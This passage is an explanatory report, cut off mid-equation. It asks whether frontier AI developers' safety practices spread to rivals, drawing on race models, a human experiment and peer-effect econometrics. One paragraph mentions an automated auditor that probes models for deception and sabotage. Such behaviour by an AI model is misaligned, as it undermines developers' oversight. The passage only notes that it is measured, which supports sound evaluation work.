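# Measuring whether AI developers' safety practices spread to their rivals

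## What it means for safety practices to spread between AI developers

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable AI models. These frontier developers decide, largely for themselves, how long to test a model before release, what safeguards to build around it, how much to publish about its dangers and when to hold it back. A developer's safety practice consists of these choices, and includes whatever it does or doesn't do to limit harm from its models. Most of these choices take time or money, and the companies compete for customers, researchers and capital, so one company's choice may well change what the others choose.

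Some observers think a company that cuts corners on safety leads its rivals to do the same, in a "race to the bottom", while others think a company that raises its standards leads its rivals to raise theirs, in a "race to the top". Both are causal claims, but people on each side tend to argue for them from the order in which companies acted.

### Two claims about competition

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, gave a careful early version of the pessimistic claim. They argue that testing, security work and research into a product's social effects take time, which is worth more to a company with rivals close behind it. If one developer spends less on safety to move faster, it can expect to gain on its rivals, which gives each of them a reason to cut its own spending. If they all make cuts,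 their relative positions are roughly what they would have been if none had, but every product is riskier. This is a collective action problem, in which all developers would do better if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by defecting.

The argument holds only if whoever comes first gains at least a moderate advantage and someone other than the company bears much of the harm from a failure. Askell and colleagues concede that there may be no first-mover advantage, since late movers can free-ride on the leader's research and wait for the market and the law to settle. Drug companies also gain from speed, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. On this account, the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market forces penalize them when a product harms people. Formal race models express conditions like these as equations.

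By 2026 the claim was in the news. When Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a long-standing critic of unregulated AI, as saying that all the companies "succumb to the incentives".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has stated the optimistic claim most fully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that rivals can adopt a safety technique once Anthropic has published it, and that market-like forces push them to match its conduct. His main evidence comes from recruitment. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he reports that those companies, "almost without fail", then take much more interest in the practice. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations,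 he said that Anthropic was first to publish a safety framework (a policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them) and that within a few months "the other companies all followed suit". In The Singju Post's transcript, he makes the causal claim explicitly, saying that Anthropic has "often caused the other companies to follow us" and has sometimes followed them.

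"All" is too strong, since Meta took 17 months. Anthropic (2026), in a review of its own record, more carefully names only OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Still, the public evidence shows only the order of events, and the evidence about recruitment comes from an interested party whose records outsiders can't check.

Some critics accept that developers push each other to be safer but say that this does too little. That pressure does not ensure that every developer acts safely, and if one careless developer could do great harm, the slowest adopter matters more than the average one. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company racing to the top is also racing towards superintelligence, and induces others to do both. Amodei concedes much of this, calling the race to the bottom "very real" and admitting that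 being ahead accelerates the field.

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, is more optimistic about competition than Amodei. He argues that the pressure to release models has produced better tools for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. He relies on Petri, an automated auditor that holds realistic conversations with a model to try to draw out deception, sabotage and similar behaviour, which a second model then scores. Over 2025 the scores improved at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but, by his account, not at xAI. This trend in model behaviour could have arisen because the three companies copied one another, because each responded to its own customers, or because all three benefited from the same research.

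### Frameworks, evaluations and system cards

Much of the evidence on either side comes from documents that developers write about themselves. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. The original design was a set of if-then commitments, under which a company must have stricter safeguards in place if a model passes a capability threshold, such as enough skill in biology to help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and tighter security around the model itself.

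Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model has passed a threshold. These range from quick sets of questions to laboratory trials that measure how much a model helps people carry out biological work. The results are less conclusive than the if-then form of the commitments suggests. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of its quick, easy biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high either, and laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Two developers can therefore both claim to test for biological risk while doing very different amounts of work, and a developer that declares a threshold "not reached" may be using a laxer standard than it did last year.

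A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a document that a developer publishes about a particular model. It describes the model's capabilities, the threats the developer considered, the results of the safety tests and the safeguards in place. The framework contains promises about models in general, and readers can look in the system card for signs that the developer kept them.

### Contagion as a counterfactual

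Contagion means a change in one developer's safety practice that causes a change in a rival's. It is downward if the rival's practice weakens and upward if it strengthens. "Causes" has a definite sense: developer B would have acted otherwise had developer A not changed. Write Y(new) for what B does after A has changed, and Y(old) for what B would have done at the same moment had A stayed as it was. The effect of contagion is

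Y(new) − Y(old).

If B tests its model for three weeks, but would have tested for five had A not cut its own schedule, the effect is minus two weeks. That is true even if B tested for eight weeks last year. Better tools may already have made three of those eight weeks unnecessary, in which case comparing the two years would wrongly attribute the whole five-week drop to A. Nobody can observe Y(old), which is five weeks in this example, so every method of measuring contagion must estimate it from something else.

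Occasionally a company commits in writing to a limited form of upward contagion. According to Williams and Freund, the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if Anthropic has strong evidence that they work better and if the cost is comparable.

A and B need not move in the same direction. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department stopped using them. Hours later, Axios reported, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics say the agreement leaves broad room for surveillance, so it is open to dispute whether OpenAI weakened its safety practices. But one company's restraint can make it more profitable for another company not to show the same restraint.

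A common shock, an outside event that moves several developers at once, can also look like contagion. California, New York and the European Union have all begun to require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and two companies that rewrite their frameworks shortly before such a rule takes effect are probably responding to it. Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, a post on a personal investing blog, suggests that some of the similarity between the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind arose this way, as parallel development under similar regulatory pressure. But Anthropic says that its policy helped inform those laws. If so, a rival that changes its practices to comply is doing so because of Anthropic, which meets the definition even though the influence passed through a legislature. A study of competitive pressure would have to treat that case separately.

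Developers' safety practices can also be similar without having spread from one to another. Companies that hire from the same small pool of researchers and sell to the same customers will tend to make similar choices even if none of them watches the others. Economists use the term "reflection problem" for the difficulty of telling whether members of a group influence each other or are merely alike.

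Timing is another problem, because plans become known before anyone acts on them in public. On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Within hours OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, its own proposal for limits on the most capable systems. The proposal looks like a reply, but it built on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist had published on 22 November, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* notes. OpenAI had also released a new safety framework on 18 November, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors in its share prospectus of 26 October. Any rival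 who read the prospectus could have reacted five weeks before the headlines, and a researcher who dated Anthropic's change to 30 November would record that reaction as coming before its cause.

Even when a developer openly acknowledges following a rival, some doubt remains about whether the rival caused the change. In September Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "we will do the same", in a post quoted in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. But three days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Outsiders do not know what OpenAI had already planned to do.

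### Four channels and their traces

Changes in safety practices can spread through competition for customers and position, as Askell and colleagues describe. If competition drives the spread, the closest rivals should react most and soonest, and they should change practices that take time or reduce sales, such as weeks of testing, launch dates, or refusals of contracts. A developer with a long lead should hardly react, because it has less reason to trade safety for speed. Competition can also raise safety standards where customers reward caution. Anthropic's app climbed to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company refused the Pentagon, and rivals could see that reward.

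Developers also learn from one another when one company shows that a safeguard works, or that it costs less than feared, and others adopt it. Anthropic says that some companies have built classifiers against biological weapons similar to its own. If practices spread through learning, adoption should follow the publication of technical detail, which may come long after the first company began using the method, and it should reach developers that do not compete with that company. Developers that have found a safeguard useful should also keep it even if its inventor drops it. Developers can also learn bad lessons. If one halves its testing and nothing goes wrong, others may conclude that they can safely do the same.

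In imitation for legitimacy, a company adopts a practice mainly because respectable companies have it. Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of its policy that it hoped to offer "a prototype for other companies", and Williams and Freund observe that many companies modelled their frameworks on it. Signs of this kind of imitation are borrowed structure and wording, several companies adopting a practice at about the same time once most of the industry has it, and new documents with no matching change in staff or testing. A respected company's example can also lead others to weaken their practices. Williams and Freund worry that others will treat Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

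Practices can also spread through pressure from staff or the public, who compare one company's conduct with another's. Amodei's story about recruits is an example. Changes made under this pressure should follow resignations, lost hires, open letters or bad press, and should tend to involve practices that staff or the public can see. thezvi suspects that some candidates cite a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead the company they turned down to overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

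The four channels can leave the same traces. If a developer's system card grows longer a month after a rival's did, any of the four could explain it. Telling them apart requires evidence about who reacted, how quickly, and how much money or effort it took, and much of that evidence is internal to the companies.

### Policy, disclosure and practice

"Safety practice" covers written policy (what a company promises), disclosed practice (what it reports having done) and actual practice (what it did), and each can spread without the others.

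Whether safety practices appear to spread can depend on which records a researcher compares. Suppose there are two developers, Alder and Birch. In March, Alder deletes from its framework a promise to stop training if its safeguards fall behind. In April, it begins to publish longer system cards that include previously private test results. In May, late for a launch, it cuts testing from four weeks to ten days. Birch leaves its own framework unchanged but copies the longer cards. It also adds a week of testing after its staff read in one of Alder's cards about a failure they had not thought of. A researcher who compares the frameworks will find that Alder weakened its own and nothing spread. From the system cards, the same researcher would conclude that good practice spreads. The testing schedules would show that Alder cut testing time while Birch added it, and the researcher might conclude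 that Birch pays no attention to Alder.

Something like Alder's spring happened at Anthropic in February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. At the same time it promised to publish Risk Reports, which go beyond system cards by giving an overall assessment of risk and the reasons for proceeding. According to Williams and Freund, it lowered none of its existing safeguards. Its policy therefore weakened and its disclosure grew, while its practice stayed the same. By the autumn it had delayed a training run by at least six weeks for security and alignment reasons, although no pause promise required it to. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported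 one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

Anthropic made a pledge on outside evaluators, and OpenAI matched it within days. By December, thezvi judged that the companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access the pledge implied, partly because they had intellectual property to protect. Any spread between the companies is therefore much easier to demonstrate for the pledge than for the access.

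Like researchers, rivals have limited knowledge of other developers' safety practices. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, OpenAI says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its own pause in September came at a "real competitive cost". A company in that position reacts to what others publish, what new hires tell it and its own guesses. Askell and colleagues note that the race they describe can occur without companies knowing what their rivals spend on safety, because expectations are enough. A developer might therefore cut its testing because it wrongly believes a competitor has done so. Strictly, this is not contagion, since the competitor changed nothing, but the developer still releases a less tested model.

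## What game models and laboratory experiments predict

Askell and colleagues argue that a developer with close rivals has a reason to cut its safety work. A game model makes such an argument exact by specifying the players, their choices and their payoffs. Its solution is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. The most useful quantity in a model for studying contagion is the reaction slope, which is how much one developer changes its safety effort when a rival changes its own by one unit. At a slope of 0.5, a firm cuts five days of testing when a rival cuts ten. A positive slope transmits improvements as well as cuts, so a race to the bottom and a race to the top can have the same slope. At a slope of zero nothing spreads, and at a negative slope a firm increases its safety effort when a rival reduces its own.

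### A race for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

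A team gets 1 if its own system succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. Against that, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its system is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

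s = µ/(en),

and every team chooses full safety once µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and maximal enmity, two teams choose 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, both choose full safety. Competition therefore does no harm in this model when skill matters enough or the rivals mind losing little enough.

Knowing more about capabilities usually raises the risk of disaster. For two bitter rivals with µ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk when capabilities are unknown, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when each team knows both. When both capabilities are known, the outcome depends on Δ, the leader's margin in capability. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety Δ below the leader's, which is not worth the risk as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e. The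 leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e, and becomes less careful as the others catch up.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a "ratchet" in which each team trims its precautions a little in response to the others, but they calculate only where the process ends. Their payoffs also imply how large each response would be. For two teams with maximal enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, the best reply to a less careful rival is a safety level of (µ + the rival's safety)/3, a slope of one third. With µ = 1, if both teams start at 0.5 and one drops to 0.2, the other would drop to 0.4.

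### Releasing now or testing first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, presents a model closer to an ordinary launch decision. Two firms each have a product that is unsafe with probability λ. A firm can release its product in the first period, after which everyone soon learns whether it is safe, and the firm withdraws it if not. Or the firm can wait a period and run a private test, which detects an unsafe product with probability β. A safe product earns a firm 1 per period if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it a liability L. Firms that release together split the market. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps a market share k, which is more than half, after its rival enters.

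The expected profit from launching immediately is

E = (1 − λ) − λL.

If E is positive, both firms release immediately, as they would if they were maximizing their joint profit, so competition doesn't change when they release. Even a monopolist releases earlier than is best for society if it is liable for too little of the harm it may cause.

Competition matters when E is negative. Take a test that catches every fault. The two firms together would then do best to wait, but each may be tempted by the advantage of going first, which is worth

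P = (weight on the second period) × (chance that both products are safe) × (k − 1/2).

In an invented example, each product has a 0.55 probability of being unsafe, L is 1, the periods have equal weight, and the two firms' risks have a correlation of 0.5. Launching now loses 0.10 on average, and both products are safe about a third of the time.

- If k is 0.9, P is 0.13. That exceeds the loss, so each firm releases early whatever the other does.
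- If k is 0.7, P is 0.065, too little to justify releasing alone. But if the rival releases as well, the two split the first-period market and each expects to lose only 0.05, so releasing pays. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Both firms would earn more if both waited.
- If k is 0.6, P is 0.033 and both firms wait.

Choi and colleagues count the first two outcomes as races to the bottom, but one firm's early release causes the other's only in the second. When k is 0.9, each firm would have launched early even if its rival had held back. Competition can therefore lead a whole industry to release its products too soon without any contagion.

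A rival's release can also make a firm prefer to wait. If the two products share the same flaws and private tests are poor, the firm can learn about its own product from what happens to the rival's. Suppose that k is 0.6, a test catches 75% of faults and the common risk is 0.56. Each firm would then release if the other were waiting, but would rather wait once the other has released. Choi and colleagues find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as the first mover's advantage grows and as the firms' technologies become more alike. As the risk rises, the typical problem changes from too much early release to too little, and at very high risk nobody releases early. The firms in the model are identical and can't spend more to make a product safer, so the model is less useful for understanding developers that differ mainly in that spending.

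### A reaction slope worked out

An illustration simpler than either model shows where a slope comes from. Two firms each choose a safety level between 0 and 1. A firm's speed is 1 minus its safety, its chance of winning is its share of the two firms' total speed, and its payoff is its safety level times that chance. Write v for one firm's speed and w for its rival's. The firm's payoff is

(1 − v) × v/(v + w).

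Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v² + 2vw − w = 0, so the firm's best reply is

v = √(w² + w) − w.

When both firms choose the same speed, v = w and 3v² = v, so each has a speed of 1/3 and a safety level of 2/3. The reaction slope, which is the derivative of the best reply, is (2w + 1)/(2√(w² + w)) − 1. At w = 1/3, this is 1.25 − 1, or 0.25.

If the rival cuts its safety from 0.67 to 0.5, a drop of 0.17, the firm's best reply is about 0.63, a drop of 0.03. If the rival can then reconsider, its best reply is 0.66, and the two firms soon return to where they began. For the lower level to last, something else must hold the rival there, such as investors who insist on an earlier launch. The slope of the firm's best reply is about 0.8 when the rival's safety is 0.9 and 0.15 when it is 0.5, so the firm responds more to a lapse by a very careful rival than to a further lapse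 by a careless one.

Contagion can also enlarge a common shock. Suppose a change in the market would lead each firm to cut its safety by 0.03 if the other firm's safety stayed the same. Each firm also reacts to the other's cut, and with a slope of 0.25 both end up 0.04 lower. Three quarters of the fall comes from the shock and one quarter from contagion, but the records show only that both firms' safety fell together.

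The slope can turn negative when safety is a selling point. Suppose some customers, such as hospitals, pay extra for a safe supplier when the alternative is a careless one. Add m × (1 − v) × w to the firm's payoff, where m is how much that business is worth compared with winning the race. At the equilibrium, 1 − 3v = 4mv², and the slope is

(4v − 1)/(1 + v).

The slope reaches zero at m = 1, where both firms choose a safety level of 0.75 and the extra business brings in half as much as the race does. At m = 2.5, both choose 0.8 and the slope is about −0.17. If the rival then lowers its safety level to 0.5, the firm raises its own to 0.92, because the rival has given up valuable customers.

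The slope can also be positive when safety attracts customers. Suppose customers divide themselves between the firms in proportion to safety, and safety reduces the profit on each sale. This mirrors the earlier example. Both firms choose 1/3, and the slope is again 0.25. One firm's improvement then leads the other to improve, as in Amodei's account of a race to the top, and one firm's lapse lets the other relax. The slope's sign depends on whether a careless rival leaves customers for a careful firm to win or only lowers the standard that firm has to match.

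### Direction, delay and position

These mechanisms would leave different traces in the records of real developers.

| Mechanism | What a firm does after a rival cuts safety or releases early | When |
|---|---|---|
| Race for a single prize | Cuts too, by less than the rival did | Once it learns of the cut, or expects it |
| Early release pays regardless | Nothing different; it was releasing early anyway | No reaction to date |
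| Fear of missing out | Releases early too | At about the same time as the rival |
| Waiting for the rival's results | Holds back | After the rival's product has been in use |
| Customers who pay for caution | Becomes safer | Once those customers start looking for another supplier |

The models offer little basis for predicting how long a delay would be, because their players choose simultaneously or in periods that don't correspond to calendar time. They imply that later rounds of a ratchet would be hard to detect. At a slope of 0.25, each reaction is a quarter the size of the change that prompted it, so the second reaction is a sixteenth the size of the original cut.

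Armstrong and colleagues predict that less capable teams take fewer precautions when each team knows only its own capability. This prediction concerns levels of safety, and laggards could be less careful without reacting more strongly to their rivals. In the worked example, if one firm has a head start that doubles its effective speed, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.72 and the laggard 0.62. The slopes of their reactions to each other are 0.23 for the leader and 0.26 for the laggard, a difference that would be very hard to detect among a handful of companies.

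### Paid participants in a two-company race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the most direct test on people, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Between June 2024 and July 2025 they recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Their average age was about 28, and 44% were South African. Each was randomly paired with a stranger, and the two played rival companies in a technological race. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more, at £2 per 100 points.

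In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player further ahead won a prize of 100 points, or the two split it if they were level.

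The danger fell only on winners. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. These three maximums were the treatments. For players who never change course, the rules give these expected earnings in points:

| Player's choice, and the rival's | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
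|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At 10%, Unsafe gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, whichever of these two choices matches the rival's gives the higher payoff. The experiment can therefore test whether people respond to an incentive to match their rival, but not whether AI companies face that incentive.

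Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and neither held. The first was that players would choose Unsafe less often in the 90% treatment than in the 60% treatment, but from the second round on they chose it 56.4% and 55.8% of the time, respectively. The second was that players' appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict their behaviour, and it did not. The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing that behaviour differed from their original model. Players in that treatment chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. (One of the paper's figure captions reverses the direction of this effect, but the summary statistics are clear.) The difference may partly reflect who took part, since 69% of players in the 10% treatment were South African, against 23% in the 60% treatment. It is not significant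 in regressions that control for nationality and other traits.

The evidence for contagion comes from exploratory analyses. In a regression that includes both players' previous moves and the gap between them, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%. But in the preregistered model, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result was not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057).

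The gap between these estimates is a small version of the reflection problem. If a rival copies a player, the rival's last move partly reflects the player's own habits, and the first regression may count those habits as influence. The second may undercount influence, because influence can itself shape a pair's shared baseline. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their figures do not isolate the causal effect of one move on the next. Comparing players' second moves after a rival's Safe or Unsafe opening would come much closer to a causal estimate, because the matching was random and a rival's opening move can't depend on the player facing it. The published regressions instead pool every round from the second onward.

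The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker still. Being behind goes with more Unsafe play mainly among players whose own last choice was Safe. In the fullest regression, the effect is just significant when both players have just chosen Safe (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the player's opening move is left out. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate changes sign, so those ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler regression that averages over these cases, players who are ahead also play Unsafe slightly more. The experiment thus gives some support to a positive reaction slope and much less to the idea that laggards drive the race.

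To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after opening with Safe or with Unsafe. Simulated players tend to imitate whoever earns more. When they do so reliably, always Unsafe prevails at a 10% maximum risk, the copier that opens Unsafe at 60%, and the copier that opens Safe at 90%. The copier that opens Safe succeeds because, against an Unsafe rival, it stays half a step behind, loses the race and so never faces the setback. In the version of the model that best fits the participants' choices, imitation is much weaker, random switching is more common, and all four strategies are in use. This version matches how often people chose Unsafe in each treatment, which is only indirect evidence that they followed these strategies.

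### Other simulated races

Experiments on other kinds of contests lend some support to the idea that competitors who are behind take more risks. In the studies that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people often take more risk when they are unlikely to win or when the winner gets most of the reward. Few of those studies involve a repeated race in which risk builds up with each choice.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and extended it to as many as five companies. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play could react quite differently to a rival's moves or to being behind. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of companies, whereas in two of Armstrong and colleagues' three cases every extra team adds danger. The language models are doubtful stand-ins for people or companies, because some could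 recite the rules but were poor at tracking the state of the race or calculating expected payoffs, and changing how they had to label their answers could change their choices. Pham and colleagues call their results exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tried.

Intelligence Rising, a strategy game developed in 2018, is richer than a two-choice game and lets participants explore possible futures for AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws its lessons about the game from structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators. These lessons can suggest mechanisms that a two-choice game leaves out, but they can't be used to estimate a reaction slope.

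### From participants to companies

Participants in the race experiment had two minutes to make each choice, answered to nobody and could lose a few pounds. The choices were labelled "SAFE" and "UNSAFE", and a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. A developer, by contrast, bears only part of the harm its mistakes may cause. This encourages it to take risks but doesn't show how strongly it reacts to its rivals.

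Players could also see far more than companies can. After every round, the screen showed their rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk. Real developers often have to guess what their rivals are doing, so they may react late, react to a rumour, or not react at all. The slope measured in the laboratory may therefore overstate how closely companies follow each other's actual practice.

Boards, staff and regulators affect a firm's payoffs as well as how quickly it reacts to rivals. If a board approves the testing schedule months ahead, the firm is less likely to respond quickly to a rival's cut. Staff who may resign over a cut make it less attractive, which should weaken downward contagion. A regulator can set a legal minimum. In the worked example, a minimum of 0.65 would halve the firm's reaction to its rival's fall, because the firm would stop at 0.65 instead of going down to 0.63.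 A firm already at the minimum could not cut further, however strong the pressure.

The laboratory result is still relevant, since people also make the decisions inside companies and may feel the same pull to match a rival. But the size of the effect can't carry over to real developers, because the game's designers chose the payoffs. Estimating it for those developers means using the companies' own records to separate rivals' influence from common causes. A few companies have also said in advance how they might react. Their safety frameworks include competitor clauses, which let them relax safeguards because of what a rival has done.

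## Separating influence from common causes

Players in the race experiment were matched at random, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were not, so common causes are harder to rule out when these companies act alike. Economists, statisticians and political scientists have faced the same problem when studying schoolchildren, borrowers and American states. Most of their solutions require many groups to compare, but frontier AI is a single group.

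### Three explanations for a parallel move

If two developers start testing their models for longer in the same spring, one may have influenced the other, both may have responded to the same outside event, or they may have made similar choices because they are alike. More than one of these explanations can be true at once.

Manski named the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991). A group's average behaviour is made up of its members' behaviour, so the members will move with the average whether or not it influences them. In *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (2000), he compares the researcher to someone watching a person and a mirror image move almost simultaneously and asking which causes the other to move.

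Manski uses "correlated effects" for common shocks and similarity together, and he splits influence into two kinds. In an endogenous interaction, a member responds to what the others do, which is contagion. In a contextual interaction, it responds to what the others are. The two can leave identical records. Take a group of developers whose testing time depends partly on their own safety staff. Write z for a developer's own staff, measured in the weeks of testing they make possible, and Z for the group's average. In one world, each developer also adds half a week for every week in the group's average testing time, m. Then m = 0.5m + Z, so m = 2Z, and a developer tests for

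z + 0.5 × 2Z = z + Z weeks.

In another world, developers ignore how long the others test, but each adds a week for every week's worth of staff in the group's average, perhaps because those staff publish useful methods. Each developer therefore tests for z + Z weeks, as in the first world. A researcher with data only on staff and testing time could not tell which world the data came from, however much they had. But if a regulator made one developer test for longer, the others would also test for longer in the first world and not in the second.

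Similarity also makes influence hard to identify, because the traits that make two parties alike often bring them together, a pattern statisticians call homophily. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of Pat and Lee, two students who become friends because both have recently had an injury, which also changes their weight. A researcher who knew only about the friendship and the weights might conclude that one student's weight had affected the other's. The paper notes that measuring every relevant trait is expensive and usually impossible. Similarly, founders of AI companies who once worked together may share a view of which risks matter, and that view could lead their companies both to watch each other closely and to build the same safeguards.

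Researchers can also mistake influence for a common cause. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that very simple imitation can produce a strong correlation between people's lasting traits and their choices, even when the traits have no direct effect on the choices. If start-ups mostly watched other start-ups, and large technology companies mostly watched each other, each group might settle on its own style of safety testing by chance. A researcher would then find that company type predicts testing style and might wrongly rule out influence. Shalizi and Thomas conclude that separating the explanations requires strong assumptions about how influence works, how well the available data capture the relevant traits, or both.

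### Correlations that arithmetic produces

Some calculations produce an apparent influence even among people who have never met. *The Perils of Peer Effects* (Angrist, 2013) begins with the crudest, which regresses each person's behaviour on the average for that person's group. The slope is exactly one, whatever the data. Angrist and most of his friends smoked a lot of cannabis in high school, while his brother and his brother's friends, ten years later, smoked little. A regression on each cohort's average would appear to explain both brothers' behaviour perfectly, but it would not show why either smoked.

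Leaving each person out of the average removes the identity but not the problem. For groups of two, Angrist shows that the slope then equals

(variance of what the pair share) / (total variance).

If conditions common to both members of a pair account for three quarters of the variation in their behaviour, regressing one member's behaviour on the other's gives a slope of 0.75 even if neither influences the other. Villagers' consumption, for example, moves together because the same weather affects all their fields.

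Random matching doesn't fully rule out common causes. Dartmouth College assigns first-year roommates at random among students with similar preferences. In Angrist's analysis of 1,589 students in 705 rooms, a student's grade average was about 0.11 points higher for each extra point in the roommate's. But the roommate's score on the SAT, an admissions test taken before the two met, had no relation to the student's grades, though students' own SAT scores predicted their own grades well. Roommates earn their grades while living together, so anything that disturbs the room can lower both students' grades. It can't affect SAT scores from before they met, so those scores are better evidence of influence, and they give no sign that an able roommate helps.

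An estimate of social influence can depend as much on the choice of group as on the data. An earlier study of the same college estimated how much social life magnifies the effect of students' habits on whether they join a fraternity or sorority. The multiplier was about 1 when the group was a room, 1.4 when it was a floor and 2.2 when it was a building. The study interpreted this increase as a sign that social forces are stronger in large groups. Angrist notes that the standard error was five times as large for buildings as for rooms, and he expects estimates to change in this way when a researcher divides a fixed sample into fewer groups.

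A study can also underestimate influence because no company is one of its own peers. *Exclusion Bias in the Estimation of Peer Effects* (Caeyers and Fafchamps, 2016) describes this bias, which is large in small groups. If five companies' safety scores average 60, a company on 80 has rivals who average 55, and a company on 40 has rivals who average 65. The company with the highest score always has the rivals with the lowest average, even if all five copy one another.

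### The standard regression and why it fails

A researcher with several years of safety scores would probably start from an equation like this:

S(i,t) = a(i) + p(t) + ρ × R(i,t−1) + e(i,t).

S(i,t) is firm i's score in period t, and R(i,t−1) is its rivals' average score one period earlier, so the rivals' move comes before the firm's own. The coefficient ρ is the reaction slope. The firm effect, a(i), is a constant for each firm that allows for lasting differences between firms. The period effect, p(t), allows for common shocks by raising or lowering every firm's score in a given period by the same amount. The error term, e(i,t), is whatever remains. Together, the lag and the two effects seem to deal with every alternative explanation.

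It fails when every firm is every other firm's rival and all rivals count equally. Suppose there are N firms and write M(t−1) for the mean score of all of them in the earlier period. The rivals' average is then

R(i,t−1) = [N × M(t−1) − S(i,t−1)] / (N − 1).

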